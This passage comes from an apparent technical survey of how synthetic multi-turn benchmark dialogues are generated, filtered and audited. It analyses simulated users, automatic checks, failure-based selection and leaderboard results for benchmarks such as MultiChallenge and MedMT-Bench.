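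| Conversations | Patient's sentiment never changes | Patient ends positive |
|---|---|---|
| Human peer support | 0.8% | 67.3% |
| Two agents, first runs | 56.9% | 7.2% |
| Two agents, with controls on topic and length | 43.7% | 19.5% |
| Single pass, first runs | 17.3% | 48.3% |
| Single pass, with controls on topic and length | 0.4% | 60.8% |

On these measures, the two-agent conversations were further from the human ones. Many of the simulated patients stayed distressed whatever the counsellor did. The comparison isn't perfectly fair because the controlled single-pass conversations were nearly twice as long, which gave the patient more chances to change. SimPsyDial, an older dataset that also used separate agents, did much better, with only 1.5% of conversations unchanged. It based its patients on real posts from people seeking help, so the material given to the agents may matter more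 than their number.

A patient's mood can change without being a response to the counsellor, so Gong and colleagues measured how well the counsellor's turn predicts the patient's next level of distress, after accounting for the patient's current level and the stage of the conversation. The link between the counsellor's emotion and the patient's next state was weaker in all eight synthetic collections than in the human one. In two-agent systems, both speakers often seemed to follow the same schedule, with distress early and hope near the end.

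In single-pass conversations by GPT-4o, asking for better responses raised the link with the counsellor's strategy only from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, compared with 0.039 bits in human conversations. Three newer models closed less than 15% of the gap. These results come from emotional support, and a user who is planning a dinner has less need to react to the assistant's feelings. But they undermine the assumption that a live exchange between agents is automatically more natural than a script.

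Gong and colleagues list some more obvious generation failures, including role drift, problems with ending the conversation, and poor control of length. In role drift, an agent slips out of its part, for instance when a patient starts to counsel the counsellor. The mistake is understandable for a model trained to be helpful, but it ruins a test dialogue because the user's turns no longer contain a user's needs. An agent that can't end a conversation may keep exchanging thanks and goodbyes, which lengthens the dialogue without adding anything to remember. MMSE and ProactBench both contain this problem with a turn limit, which is ten in ProactBench.

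Harfi and colleagues lost 9 of 207 conversations, about 4%, because the planner or user agent violated a constraint. This gives a rough idea of how often agents break explicit rules, though it can include only violations that the team or its software noticed. It would not include a user agent that obeys every rule but ignores what the assistant has just written.

A simulated user can also give away too much. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) warn in *τ-Knowledge* that many user simulators accidentally reveal what will happen later, becoming "unwitting oracles". Their benchmark simulates customer support at a bank, with a new live conversation for each run. They control the user at key moments with conditional rules. For example, if the agent freezes all three debit cards, the user reveals that one of them was in a jacket pocket after all. An LLM writes the rest of the user's messages freely.

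Rules of this kind specify the user agent's next step, so it doesn't need to know why the moment matters. ProactBench instead instructs its user agent not to reveal the hidden goal unless the planner asks for it.

A user's mistake has different consequences in a live simulation than in a fixed history. In a live simulation, a user who gives the wrong account number can make a sound assistant fail, and the mistake may not recur in the next run. Shi and colleagues had to re-audit all the conversations after their main experiments to make sure that no model had succeeded through an unintended shortcut. In a fixed history, an editor has to correct the mistake only once.

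### Whose replies fill the history

With a fixed history, however, the tested model may have to follow up advice from another model that it would never have given itself, or stand by a claim it never made. Earlier replies can also influence later ones. Yang and colleagues describe a "snowball effect" in which one badly formatted turn makes further bad turns much more likely. They use the effect deliberately in one of their failure types, but a subtler version could occur in any history.

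In their benchmark of spoken conversations, Gosai and colleagues defend fixed histories by comparing them with another method, in which each model answers a series of recorded user messages and builds up its own side of the conversation. If a model's first reply differs even slightly from the original, a later recording may stop making sense. For example, the user might thank the assistant for a restaurant recommendation it never made. The rubric could become invalid for the same reason. A fixed history avoids this drift and gives every model the same context.

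This is a good argument against recorded messages, but it leaves open whether the results would change if a different model had supplied the assistant's turns. Those turns came from GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gosai and colleagues also tested both models. Each might do better when continuing its own wording. But people ended each conversation when one of the two models had failed, which should lower their scores. GPT-4o Audio Preview scored 25.4% with text output, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 46.9%, the second-best result overall. We can't tell from the scores alone which effect was stronger. Models that normally speak also received the earlier assistant turns as text, so even the form of the history was unusual for them.

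Harfi and colleagues tested this directly by rerunning the conversations for 20 blueprints, four from each of five subject areas, from the first turn with GPT-5.5 as the responder instead of Gemini 2.5 Pro. They compared the scores of 11 models on the old and new versions. The overall rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.80, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

Agreement was lower for some kinds of trigger. It was 0.76 where the model has to combine several details, 0.64 where it has to interpret a single detail, and 0.59 after the user has finished the task. Harfi and colleagues call all four correlations statistically significant, but the 0.59 correlation has a p-value of 0.055, above the usual limit of 0.05. They also base their main claim about the models on this kind of trigger.

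GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick took the last two places with both sets of histories, but Qwen3.5-9B came first on single-detail triggers with Gemini's histories and seventh with GPT-5.5's. Fixed histories therefore seem good enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but a difference of one or two places could easily depend on which model wrote the assistant's turns.

The scores for a given model and kind of trigger shifted by 9.4 percentage points on average, and by 28.8 points at most. Chance alone could produce shifts of about that size, because each comparison rests on only about 20 replies in the new conversations and 30 in the old ones. Only two of the 33 comparisons had a 95% confidence interval that excluded zero, which is also about as many as chance would produce.

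Nine of the 11 models scored higher overall on the new histories. Harfi and colleagues conclude that Gemini's conversations are slightly harder and that their published scores are therefore conservative. But the new versions also had fewer scored replies, about 63 for most models compared with about 94 in the old ones. The planner also marks new triggers and writes new criteria for each new conversation, and these may have been easier. These changes make the correlation of 0.80 more reassuring, because the rankings stayed fairly similar even though much of the test was new.

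There is little sign that models do better with histories from their own family. When GPT-5.5 replaced Gemini as the partner, the two OpenAI models gained 10.4 and 12.7 points, more than most. However, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 13.5, and the three Gemini models gained between 3.4 and 11.5 even though the partner was no longer from their family.

Harfi and colleagues could make these numbers easier to interpret by running the same 20 blueprints again with Gemini 2.5 Pro still in the assistant's role. If the rankings from the two Gemini runs also correlated at about 0.80, the disagreement would come from ordinary variation between conversations, and the choice of responder would hardly matter. If they correlated at 0.95, the choice would matter a good deal. The team estimates that regenerating all 198 dialogues costs between $80 and $120, so repeating 20 would be cheap.

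## Automatic checks before people see the drafts

Turning a MultiChallenge draft into a finished item takes a person more than an hour on average, so it makes sense to repair or discard the worst drafts before people see them. Builders use three kinds of automatic check. Deterministic rules, written in ordinary code, check properties such as whether user and assistant turns alternate. In a checklist review, an LLM judge answers set questions about the draft, such as whether the user contradicts an earlier message. In a trial answer, a model attempts the final request, and the builders use the result to judge whether the conversation contains enough information to answer it.

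The most detailed accounts of automatic checks come from five projects other than MultiChallenge and MedMT-Bench. Two built training data, two built conversational-memory benchmarks, and one built a live simulation.

### What a rule can settle

In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated conversations to train assistants to consider a user's unspoken beliefs and goals. A program checks that each conversation's data has the required format, that its number of turns, speaker order and length are allowed, that the record of the simulated user's changing mental state is complete, and that the conversation matches a user profile.

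Such rules take almost no compute and return the same result every time, but they don't test meaning. A conversation in which the simulated patient starts to counsel the counsellor would still pass a check that the speakers alternate. Wang and colleagues therefore add two checks by an LLM judge, which is a different model from those that wrote the conversation. One check scores how consistent the user is with the persona, and the other flags conflicts with the persona's fixed attributes.

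Rules can also check that a dialogue contains the text a question depends on. *Reconstructing the Right Episode* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SCALE-QA, a conversational-memory benchmark with 3,000 multiple-choice questions about long threads that mix many topics. Each question comes with the exact turns that support its answer, and a program confirms that those turns appear in the conversation. In the nut-allergy dialogue from MultiChallenge, the builders could store the sentence about the allergy as the anchor and have a program look for it in the fourth user message. This would catch an agent or editor accidentally removing the allergy while rewriting that message, but it wouldn't show whether the allergy matters to the final request.

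### Five checks on the anchor

*Jais 3* (Jais Team, 2026) describes a more thorough audit. The team generated 12,255 conversations in English and Arabic to help train Jais 3, a family of language models for Arabic speakers. The planner, user agent and responder that produced the conversations follow the structure of the MultiChallenge pipeline. Although the conversations aren't used to score models, 8,063 of them have the form of a test dialogue, with a final user turn that depends on an anchor in one of MultiChallenge's four ways.

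The audit of these conversations has five parts. For each part, the table shows how the nut-allergy dialogue would pass and a change that would make it fail.

| Check | Requirement | Nut-allergy dialogue | A change that would cause a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The anchor is in the visible conversation | The user mentions the allergy in the fourth message | Only the planner's blueprint mentions it |
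| Separation | At least one exchange lies between the anchor and the final turn | Three exchanges do | The user first mentions it in the seventh message, just before the final one |
| No restatement | The final turn doesn't repeat the anchor | The user asks for a surprise and its ingredients, without mentioning nuts | The user asks for a surprise that is safe for someone with her allergy |
| Version validity | It is clear which version of the anchor applies | There is one allergy, and the user never revises it | The user later says that she may have outgrown it |
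| Counterfactual dependency | Changing the anchor changes the correct answer | If she were allergic to shellfish instead, an almond cake would be fine | The user ends by asking for a playlist |

The restatement check covers only the final user turn, so it misses earlier reminders. If the assistant's seventh reply described a dessert as nut-free, the tested model would have a reminder directly before the final request, and the dialogue would still meet all five requirements. Counting the distance from the last mention by either speaker would be stricter.

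The version validity check matters most in versioned editing. In MultiChallenge's workshop example, the user asks to return to the schedule from before the ending time changed. If the ending time had changed twice, two schedules would fit the request, and a model could reasonably return either. The Jais Team also describes the check more broadly, as a test that the anchor is unambiguous, so it applies to facts and instructions as well as documents.

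Counterfactual dependency is the most important of the five checks, because a detail can be present, distant, unrepeated and clear but still have no bearing on the last request. The team applies this check only to conversations that it qualifies under a strict standard. In the others, the final answer must still be consistent with the anchor, but it can meet that requirement even when the anchor is irrelevant, as any playlist is consistent with a nut allergy. The claim that the structural checks "guarantee the long-range dependency" is therefore convincing only for the strict group.

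A test dialogue can be easy to pass by luck even when the right answer depends on an earlier turn. A model that doesn't account for the user's nut allergy might still suggest panna cotta, which normally contains no nuts. Builders could estimate this risk by sending the final message to a model many times without the history. If six in ten replies suggested nut-free dishes, a model that didn't account for the allergy would pass about 60% of the time.

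The Jais Team repairs conversations that narrowly fail the audit and then audits them again. Many of the others are good conversations that lack a dependency, so the team checks them turn by turn and uses the sound ones, which make up the remaining 4,192 conversations, as general training material. Benchmark builders can't reuse a dialogue without a working anchor in this way. The team doesn't report how many conversations failed each check. Those counts would have shown where generating agents most often go wrong.

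### Approval from two model families

Two judges, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and Google's Gemma 4 31B, must both approve a conversation on every criterion that applies to it. The same two models also generate the conversations, so this rule prevents either model from passing its own work without the other's approval.

The judges assess a new final answer, which a model writes from the visible conversation alone, without seeing the original answer. If the original was right only because its writer knew the plan, the new answer should expose the problem.

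The second judge helps more when its mistakes differ from the first judge's. Suppose each judge wrongly approves 20% of faulty conversations and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones (invented figures). If their errors are independent, both judges approve only 4% of the faulty conversations, but they also approve only 81% of the sound ones, compared with 90% for a single judge. If they always err on the same conversations, both approve 20% of the faulty ones and the second judge has no effect.

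The team found some evidence for both possibilities when the same two models checked the facts in another dataset, of questions and answers about Arab countries. Qwen flagged dialectal and general answers more often, while the examples that only Gemma flagged were more likely to contain a real error, usually a wrong name. The judges therefore differ in useful ways. But the generator and both judges sometimes got the same fact wrong, so the team added a check against Wikipedia for the most error-prone topics.

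Long conversations may well produce shared errors too, since judges can lose track of the same earlier details as the models they assess.

Unanimous approval suits training data because a lost conversation is easy to replace. In a benchmark, it could remove the subtlest items, where a judge is most likely to misjudge the right answer. The fresh final answer causes a bigger problem. The Jais Team needs that answer to respect the anchor so that the model in training has a good example to learn from, but a benchmark builder is looking for dialogues in which models' answers don't respect it. A benchmark can therefore reuse the structural audit almost unchanged, but it can't require a successful answer.

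### Rewriting a faulty message

A check can also lead to an automatic repair. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) describes a live simulation in which a simulated user talks to assistants that can call software tools. Before a user message enters the conversation, a checker compares it with a list of eleven faults, such as repeating an earlier message or ignoring what the assistant has just said. If the checker finds a fault, a fixer rewrites the message. The same model, Qwen3-32B, writes, checks and fixes the messages.

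To measure the effect of this step, Gholami and colleagues ran it on 1,272 user messages that the simulator had written without it. The checker flagged 543, and the fixer changed 536. A separate rule-based program counted 335 faults in the original versions of those 536 messages and 197 in the revised versions, a reduction of 41%. The number of faults fell in 167 messages, rose in 37 and stayed the same in 332.

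Gholami and colleagues admit that the measurement is circular. The program's rules and the checker's list describe faults in the same terms, so the fixer was working towards something close to the test. They therefore ran a blind comparison with human judgement on 120 randomly chosen rewritten messages. Each item showed the preceding conversation and the two versions, unlabelled and in random order, with no option to call a tie. The revision won in 76 of the 120 cases (63.3%, 95% confidence interval 54% to 72%).

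The result varies considerably with the fault that the checker had reported. A message can appear in more than one row of the table.

| Reported fault | Revision preferred |
|---|---|
| Ignores the conversation so far | 26 of 34 |
| Repeats an earlier message | 13 of 17 |
| Doesn't move the task forward | 34 of 45 |
| Reuses a sentence pattern, with no other fault | 27 of 47 |
| Too long | 5 of 19 |

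Reused sentence patterns were the most common complaint, appearing in about three-quarters of the flagged messages. When they were the only fault, the preference for the revision was too weak to distinguish from chance. Shortening long messages seems to have made them worse, although 19 cases are too few to be sure. Gholami and colleagues suggest that the fixer cut details people valued.

The comparison suggests that the fixer usually improves the messages it rewrites. It doesn't measure how many faults the checker missed, because all 120 pairs came from messages the checker had flagged. The other 729 messages went through without a human comparison.

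An automatic fixer can damage test dialogues in ways that don't arise in simulated customer-service calls. Anchors are often passing remarks, so a checker could easily report the aside about the nut allergy as unnecessary detail, and the fixer would then delete the one sentence on which the test depends. A fixer could also bring the anchor back shortly before the final turn. In the 120 pairs, 43% of the revised messages began by acknowledging the assistant's last reply, compared with 20% of the originals, and such an acknowledgement could repeat the allergy if the assistant had just mentioned it. Builders who use a fixer should therefore repeat the structural audit after every rewrite, as the Jais Team does after its repairs.

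Gholami and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini score the user's side of whole conversations from 0 to 1, and the results are a reason not to use an LLM judge to screen for realism. The judge gave the simulated user 0.77 for realism but gave human-written dialogues from an older benchmark only 0.61, even after the team had removed those with only one line. Differences in conversation length and assistant behaviour may explain some of the gap. Still, discarding drafts that score below 0.7 might remove the ones that read most like human writing.

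The same judge was also insensitive to vagueness. When GPT-4o-mini played the user, 43% of its messages contained no concrete reference, such as a name or identifier, compared with 19% for Qwen3-32B. Yet the two models' overall scores were nearly the same, at 0.858 and 0.862. A vague message contains little that a judge can mark down, but a test dialogue needs specific details to serve as anchors.

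### Trial answers and what they remove

Feng and colleagues test SCALE-QA questions with and without the relevant conversation turns. In one example, a user's organisation requires new projects to run on a single consumer graphics card or ordinary processor, and much later the user asks which language model to choose. The right option is FastText, a small and old system, while the wrong options include the larger BERT-Large. A model should be able to choose FastText when the relevant turns are in its prompt. The question should be hard without the conversation, since otherwise a model could answer it without knowing the organisation's policy.

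On the finished benchmark, Gemma 2 9B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both answered every question correctly when they had the evidence. Without it, they got 7.6% and 18.1% right, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. These low scores make sense because the writers chose wrong options that look sensible to anyone who doesn't know the local rule. The perfect scores are less impressive because the machine filters had already selected questions for being answerable with the evidence.

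The machine filters, which include the format rules and the evidence match, accepted 28.8% of the generated candidates. Three human reviewers then accepted 84.3% of the candidates they reviewed, for a combined yield of about 24%. Feng and colleagues don't report the number of candidates. If the reviewers saw every candidate that passed the filters, and the 3,000 published questions are all that they accepted, there were about 12,400 candidates at the start, of which the reviewers saw about 3,560 and rejected about 560.

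The reviewers checked whether each question was answerable and had only one right answer, whether the evidence supported that answer, and whether the wrong options were ambiguous. The machine filters had already tested some of this, yet people still rejected nearly one in six. This gives a rough idea of what would have entered the benchmark without human review. The 28.8% is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many of the rejected candidates were sound.

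*MOSAIC* (Tsang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on wrongful rejections. It is also a conversational-memory benchmark, but its histories include images, video and audio. Most questions require the model to combine facts from different parts of the history. For others, the builders removed the necessary evidence, so the correct response is to say that the answer is unknown.

Before creating the media, Tsang and colleagues test the plan for each question. An LLM judge removes each required fact in turn and checks whether the question can still be answered, which would mean that the fact wasn't needed. The judge also looks for twelve named faults, including a question that gives away its answer and a photograph that the surrounding text makes unnecessary. The system tries to repair a faulty plan up to three times and discards it if the repairs fail.

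This deletion test works well when a question has one short answer, such as a brand name in a photograph. It would be misleading for the nut-allergy dialogue because the request for a surprise is still answerable without the allergy, and more desserts become acceptable. The Jais Team's check suits open-ended requests better because it tests whether the correct answer changes.

The plans that survived became 1,050 complete items, which then went through further filters.

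| Stage | Questions with an answer | Questions that call for a refusal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete items | – | – | 1,050 |
| After checks of structure and meaning | 864 | 140 | 1,004 |
| After the trial by a model | 745 | – | – |
| After a further automatic quality check | 740 | 139 | 879 |
| After people restored wrongly rejected items | 784 | 139 | 923 |

The trial model was MiMo-V2.5, which can process text, images, video and audio. It rejected 119 of the 864 questions that had an answer. Three annotators later audited a sample of 100 items, and the team restored 44 questions that the trial had wrongly rejected, so at least 37% of the trial's rejections were mistakes. The true share may be higher, because the audit may not have included every rejected question.

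These 44 questions are valid, but a capable model couldn't answer them, so they are probably among the harder ones. Leaving them out would have made the benchmark easier and biased it towards what MiMo-V2.5 can do. Partly for this reason, Tsang and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 3.5, for their main experiments.

Some faulty items remained. From the audit and a further 100 questions that had passed the trial, the team estimates that about 97.8% of the 784 answerable questions have a correct reference answer and about 96.6% have enough evidence in the history. This would leave roughly 17 questions with a wrong answer and 27 without enough evidence.

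When a model fails an adversarial test dialogue, the dialogue may be impossible to answer, or it may be working as its builders intended. Feng and colleagues' trial with only the relevant turns offers a way to tell these cases apart. For example, a builder could put the nut allergy directly beside the request for a surprise and ask a model to respond. If the model avoids nuts in this short version but suggests them after the full conversation, the dialogue is probably fair and the failure real.

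If several models fail even the short version, a person should look for a missing fact before counting the failures as evidence of difficulty. The MedMT-Bench question about an unnamed symptom after surgery is probably such a case, because shortening the history wouldn't help a model identify the symptom.

### Auditing the drafts that pass

After filtering, builders can have people check a sample of the remaining conversations, as Wang and colleagues did for the Mind2Dialogue corpus. This usually produces a violation rate, the share of checked conversations in which people found at least one fault on their list. A low rate suggests that those faults are rare, but it doesn't measure faults that weren't on the list.

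If the auditors used the same questions as the two LLM judges in that project, they would check only for consistency with the persona and conflicts with its fixed attributes. A conversation in which a vegetarian user stays vegetarian would pass even if the assistant gave dangerously wrong medical advice. The nut-allergy dialogue would also pass if the user's final message reminded the assistant about the allergy, even though the reminder would make the dialogue useless as a test of memory.

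An audit of accepted drafts also can't show how many good ones the filters rejected. Tsang and colleagues found their 44 valid questions only because people looked at rejected items too. Builders could estimate both kinds of error by sampling accepted and rejected drafts separately and giving the auditors a checklist that includes the Jais Team's five checks on the anchor.

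## Keeping only the dialogues that models fail

A draft can pass every automatic check and still be too easy, so the builders also discard drafts that too few models fail. MultiChallenge keeps a dialogue only if at least three of the panel's six models fail it. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues chose this rule so that each dialogue would represent a weakness that several models share.

MedMT-Bench describes its rule less precisely. After the verifier's trial, the medical editors keep the questions that "multiple models failed to answer correctly", but Yang and colleagues don't state how many failures were required or which models were on the panel. An evaluation agent selected 5,167 of 13,000 synthetic dialogues for manual work, and 400 of those (7.7%) became test items. The manual stage combined the failure filter with editing and the removal of faulty dialogues, so we can't tell how many were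 dropped because models answered them correctly.

Audio MultiChallenge needs only one failure, by whichever of the two models the contributor is talking to.

### The ceiling on the panel's score

A failure filter limits how well the panel can do. Suppose the panel has *n* models and at least *k* of them must fail each dialogue. Then each dialogue that stays in the benchmark has at most *n* − *k* passes. Over *N* dialogues, the panel gives *Nn* replies, of which at most *N*(*n* − *k*) are passes, so its mean accuracy is at most

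(*n* − *k*) / *n* = 1 − *k*/*n*.

For MultiChallenge, the limit is 1 − 3/6, or 50%. It applies to the six models' average on the replies that the filter counted, so a single model can score higher. In principle, three models could pass every dialogue if the other three failed them all.

MultiChallenge emphasises in its abstract that all frontier models score below 50%, but the selection rule makes this weak evidence of difficulty. Although the rule doesn't force each model below 50%, it prevents all six from scoring above 50% on those replies. If the six had been about equally good, they would all have scored roughly 50% or less, however easy the original pool was.

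The actual scores contain more information. According to the human raters, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 41.4% and o1-preview 37.2%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro (20.0%), Llama 3.1 405B (14.9%), Mistral Large (14.6%) and GPT-4o (12.5%). The mean is about 23%, less than half of what the rule allows. (The running text of the paper gives slightly lower figures for the top three, but the abstract agrees with the table on Claude's score.)

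These percentages fit whole numbers of dialogues if the four failure types contain 70, 118, 41 and 44 items, which differs slightly from the published split but has the same total of 273. On that basis, 382 of the panel's 1,638 replies passed, so the average dialogue had 4.6 failures, above the required minimum of three. If these are the replies that the filter counted, at most 127 dialogues had exactly three failures, and at least 146, more than half, had four or more.

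MedMT-Bench doesn't state its rule, but the seven models that people scored had a mean accuracy of 47.3%. If those seven were the panel and selection used those same scored replies, then by the same reasoning the rule can't have required more than three models to fail a dialogue, because requiring four would have limited the mean to 42.9%.

None of these scores measures how often models fail in ordinary conversations, because the agents were looking for failures and the filter then kept only the dialogues that models failed.

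### Failures that happen by chance

A language model usually generates text with some randomness, so it can pass a dialogue on one attempt and fail it on the next. A filter based on a single attempt therefore keeps some dialogues that the model would normally pass.

The table shows what remains of a hypothetical pool of 1,000 dialogues under different filters, with rounded numbers. A model passes half of the dialogues 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time. The last row uses six models with these pass rates and independent chance errors.

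| Rule for keeping a dialogue | Easy dialogues kept | Hard dialogues kept | Expected pass rate on a new attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 500 | 500 | 60% |
| The model fails once | 50 | 350 | 37.5% |
| The model fails twice in a row | 5 | 245 | 31.2% |
| At least three of six models fail | 8 | 465 | 31.0% |

In the second row, the same model has three scores. It passes 60% of the whole pool. On the kept dialogues, it passes 0% if the builders count the replies that got those dialogues selected, and 37.5% on new replies, because (50 × 0.9 + 350 × 0.3) / 400 = 0.375. The 37.5% measures how hard the finished test is for that model.

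When a filter keeps dialogues based on one failure, the expected drop in average pass rate from the whole pool to the kept dialogues is the variance of the pass rates divided by one minus their mean. Here the variance is 0.09 and the mean is 0.6, so the drop is 0.09 / 0.4, or 22.5 percentage points. If the model had a 60% chance of passing each dialogue, the variance would be zero. The filter would then discard 600 of the 1,000 dialogues, and the remaining 400 would be no harder than those discarded.

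The last row shows why a panel is a better filter than one model. Three of six models rarely fail the same easy dialogue by chance, so the rule keeps only about 8 of the 500 easy ones. It also keeps more of the hard dialogues than the other filters do. Asking one model twice produces a set of similar difficulty but loses more than half of the hard dialogues.

A panel also reduces the gap between scores on old and new replies. In this example, the six models would have a mean score of about 27% on the replies used for filtering and 31% on new ones. This gap of about 4 percentage points is much smaller than the one between 0% and 37.5%.

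### Whether the published scores use new replies

For MultiChallenge, it isn't clear which replies produced the published scores. Human raters judged the six models' anonymous replies to a dialogue side by side, and two layers of reviewers then checked the verdicts. The scores may come from a separate evaluation after the benchmark was complete. But applying the filter also required judging six replies to each dialogue, and reusing those verdicts would have been natural.

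The results for individual dialogues could settle the question. If any accepted dialogue had fewer than three failures in the scored replies, the filter must have used different replies or different verdicts. The averages alone don't help, since 23% is under the ceiling in either case.

Yang and colleagues also don't state whether they collected new replies. They ran the automatic scoring three times, and the results varied by no more than 0.6 points. This tests the judge's stability but doesn't show how much the scores would change if the models answered the questions again.

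The audio benchmark is a little clearer. Gosai and colleagues test every model on the stored history, so the two models used in the recordings presumably had to answer the final turn again. Their mean score of about 36% doesn't confirm this, because that score would also be possible if the original failures had counted. In that case, each dialogue would count as a failure for at least one of the two models, and their mean score could be at most 50%.

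Models outside the panel played no part in the selection, so their replies are always new. If the panel models are scored on their old replies, they are at a small disadvantage to outside models that is unrelated to ability.

### Panel models against outsiders

New replies remove the panel's disadvantage from chance, but the panel has another disadvantage. Suppose three panel models tend to suggest almond cake whenever someone mentions Sicily. A dialogue that exploits this habit will pass the filter, and a model outside the panel that lacks the habit will answer it correctly. The outside model has its own bad habits, but a dialogue that only it would fail never gets into the benchmark.

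Sirdeshmukh and colleagues accept that their benchmark is "inevitably biased" against the six panel models, but they point out that the open models they tested later still scored below Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. The seven open models scored between 11.1% and 23.2% under automatic scoring, compared with 42.8% for Claude and 35.7% for o1-preview.

However, that comparison shows only that the bias wasn't large enough to put weaker models ahead of the two strongest ones. The other four panel models give a more useful comparison. Llama 3.3 70B scored 23.2%, higher than all four. Even Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, scored 16.9%, slightly more than the panel's much larger Llama 3.1 405B (16.5%) and clearly more than Mistral Large (13.3%) and GPT-4o (12.9%).

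This surprising result comes partly from the averaging, which gives each failure type equal weight even though versioned editing has only 41 dialogues, 15 of which the 3B model passed. Across all 273 dialogues, the 3B model passed 39 (14.3%), fewer than Llama 3.1 405B with 45 (16.5%) but more than Mistral Large with 33 (12.1%) and GPT-4o with 30 (11.0%). Differences of six or nine dialogues could easily be chance. But on most tests GPT-4o would beat a 3B model by a wide margin, and it didn't here. The panel's disadvantage is a plausible reason, although a few lucky passes by the small model may have contributed.

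The filter's bias against any one panel model is also limited, because that model's failure decides whether a dialogue is included only when exactly two of the other five models fail. If at least three others fail, the dialogue is included anyway. Under the earlier assumption that the filter used the scored replies, at most 127 dialogues had exactly three failures, which makes at most 381 of the panel's 1,256 failures, or 30%. None of the other failures changed the selection on its own. The filter therefore mainly penalizes weaknesses that several panel models share, and puts a model with unusual weaknesses at less of a disadvantage.

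Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also argue that comparisons between future models from the six families and existing open models will be fair. This assumes that new models don't inherit their predecessors' weaknesses, which is doubtful because developers often reuse training data and methods. Later rankings show no obvious penalty for the panel's families, since Meta, Google and OpenAI all had models on the panel and hold the top places on the April 2026 leaderboard. But their newer models may be good enough to rank highly despite a penalty. Scale AI is more cautious on its leaderboard page, where it warns that comparing other models directly with the original six "might not be strictly fair".

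### How the filter can hide a cause of difficulty

A failure filter can also mislead researchers who want to know what makes a dialogue hard. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found no visible trend between the number of turns and the models' scores, and concluded that the difficulty probably comes from the reasoning the conversation requires, not its length. Gosai and colleagues found no meaningful relationship with the number of turns either.

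But the filter would weaken such a relationship even if it existed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20% of short dialogues and 60% of long ones are hard, and that models pass hard dialogues 20% of the time and easy ones 90% of the time. In the whole pool, models would pass 76% of the short dialogues and 48% of the long ones, a difference of 28 points. With six equally good models, the three-of-six rule would remove nearly all the easy dialogues from both groups. The expected pass rates on new replies would then be 24% for short dialogues and 21% for long ones, a difference of about three points.

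The effect of length would instead appear in the share of dialogues the filter keeps, which in this example is about 60% of the long ones and 21% of the short ones. Builders who want to study why models fail should therefore also record the length and type of the rejected dialogues.

If the MedMT-Bench filter had the same flattening effect, the decline that Yang and colleagues found in longer conversations may have been steeper in the unfiltered dialogues. The range of lengths also matters, because a benchmark whose dialogues have at most ten turns can't show how models perform after thirty.

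### Scores at publication and since

| Benchmark | Best score at publication | Best later score |
|---|---|---|
| MultiChallenge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 41.4% | Muse Spark, 75.5% (April 2026) |
| MedMT-Bench | GPT-5, 59.8% | – |
| Audio MultiChallenge, all systems | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, 54.7% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 60.4% (autumn 2026) |
| Audio MultiChallenge, spoken replies | Qwen 3 Omni, 24.3% | GPT-Realtime-2, 48.5% (autumn 2026) |

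Even the first entry is not fully certain. The winning model is the June 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one version of the paper, but the October 2024 release in the conference abstract by Sirdeshmukh and colleagues. The leaderboard page also lists the October release as the panel member.

All 17 models scored below 60% on MedMT-Bench when people graded the leading ones, although the automatic judge gave GPT-5 60.5%. In the human scoring, Claude 4 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus followed GPT-5 at 53.5% and 53.0%, and GPT-4o came last of the seven human-graded models at 31.5%. Seven open models took only the text questions, and their automatic scores ranged from 18.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 46.3% for Baichuan-M2, which had extensive medical training.

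The rise on MultiChallenge from 41% to 75% overstates the progress somewhat because the test changed in between. Scale AI replaced the judge and revised 54 tasks, about a fifth of the benchmark (Gupta and Siegel, 2026, *MultiChallenge Update*). The team tightened the scoring questions and removed cases in which several answers could reasonably count as correct. Such changes can raise a model's score even if its replies don't improve.

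Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a better starting point. It was the strongest model when the leaderboard opened in early 2025, and it scores 51.6% on the revised version. Meta's Muse Spark scores about 24 points higher, which is still a large improvement for one year.

In March 2026, Gupta and Siegel noticed that the three leading models were within 2.5 points of each other and wondered whether 66% might be a "soft ceiling" for current methods. By April, Scale AI's *MultiChallenge* leaderboard showed Muse Spark at 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro at 69.2%. The apparent ceiling had come from which models were listed. This ranking predates Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest flagship, so the best score today may be higher.

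The gains were uneven across failure types. In the March results, Gemini 3 Pro passed 82% of the inference memory dialogues, which test whether a model remembers details such as a user's nut allergy. Versioned editing tests whether a model can keep track of which version the user wants back, such as an earlier schedule. The best score on it was 57.5%, and the average was about 38.5%.

Gupta and Siegel also report that open models "remain far behind the frontier". The best of their three examples is DeepSeek V3.1, at 46.1%. They leave out Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It scored 61.4% on the same leaderboard, which in February put it about four points behind the leader and ahead of every Claude model listed.

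Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.0% without extended reasoning and only 37.2% with the maximum amount, although reasoning helps most other models. A technical problem such as truncated replies could explain the drop, so these scores alone don't show that reasoning harms the model's memory.

The leaderboard's margins of error are also narrow. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score has a 95% interval of ±1.7 points, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's has one of ±0.4. Sampling only 273 dialogues would by itself give an interval of roughly ±5 or 6 points, so the published intervals probably reflect repeated runs on the same dialogues. They measure how stable a score is on this test but understate how much it might change with another 273 dialogues of the same kind.

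Smaller models still score low on MultiChallenge. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, a paper from September 2026, describes a language model that a company can run on its own servers. The model scored 37.4% on the English version and 34.1% on a Russian one, which put it second among the six models compared. Differences in judges and settings may make these scores hard to compare with Scale AI's, but both are far below the maximum.

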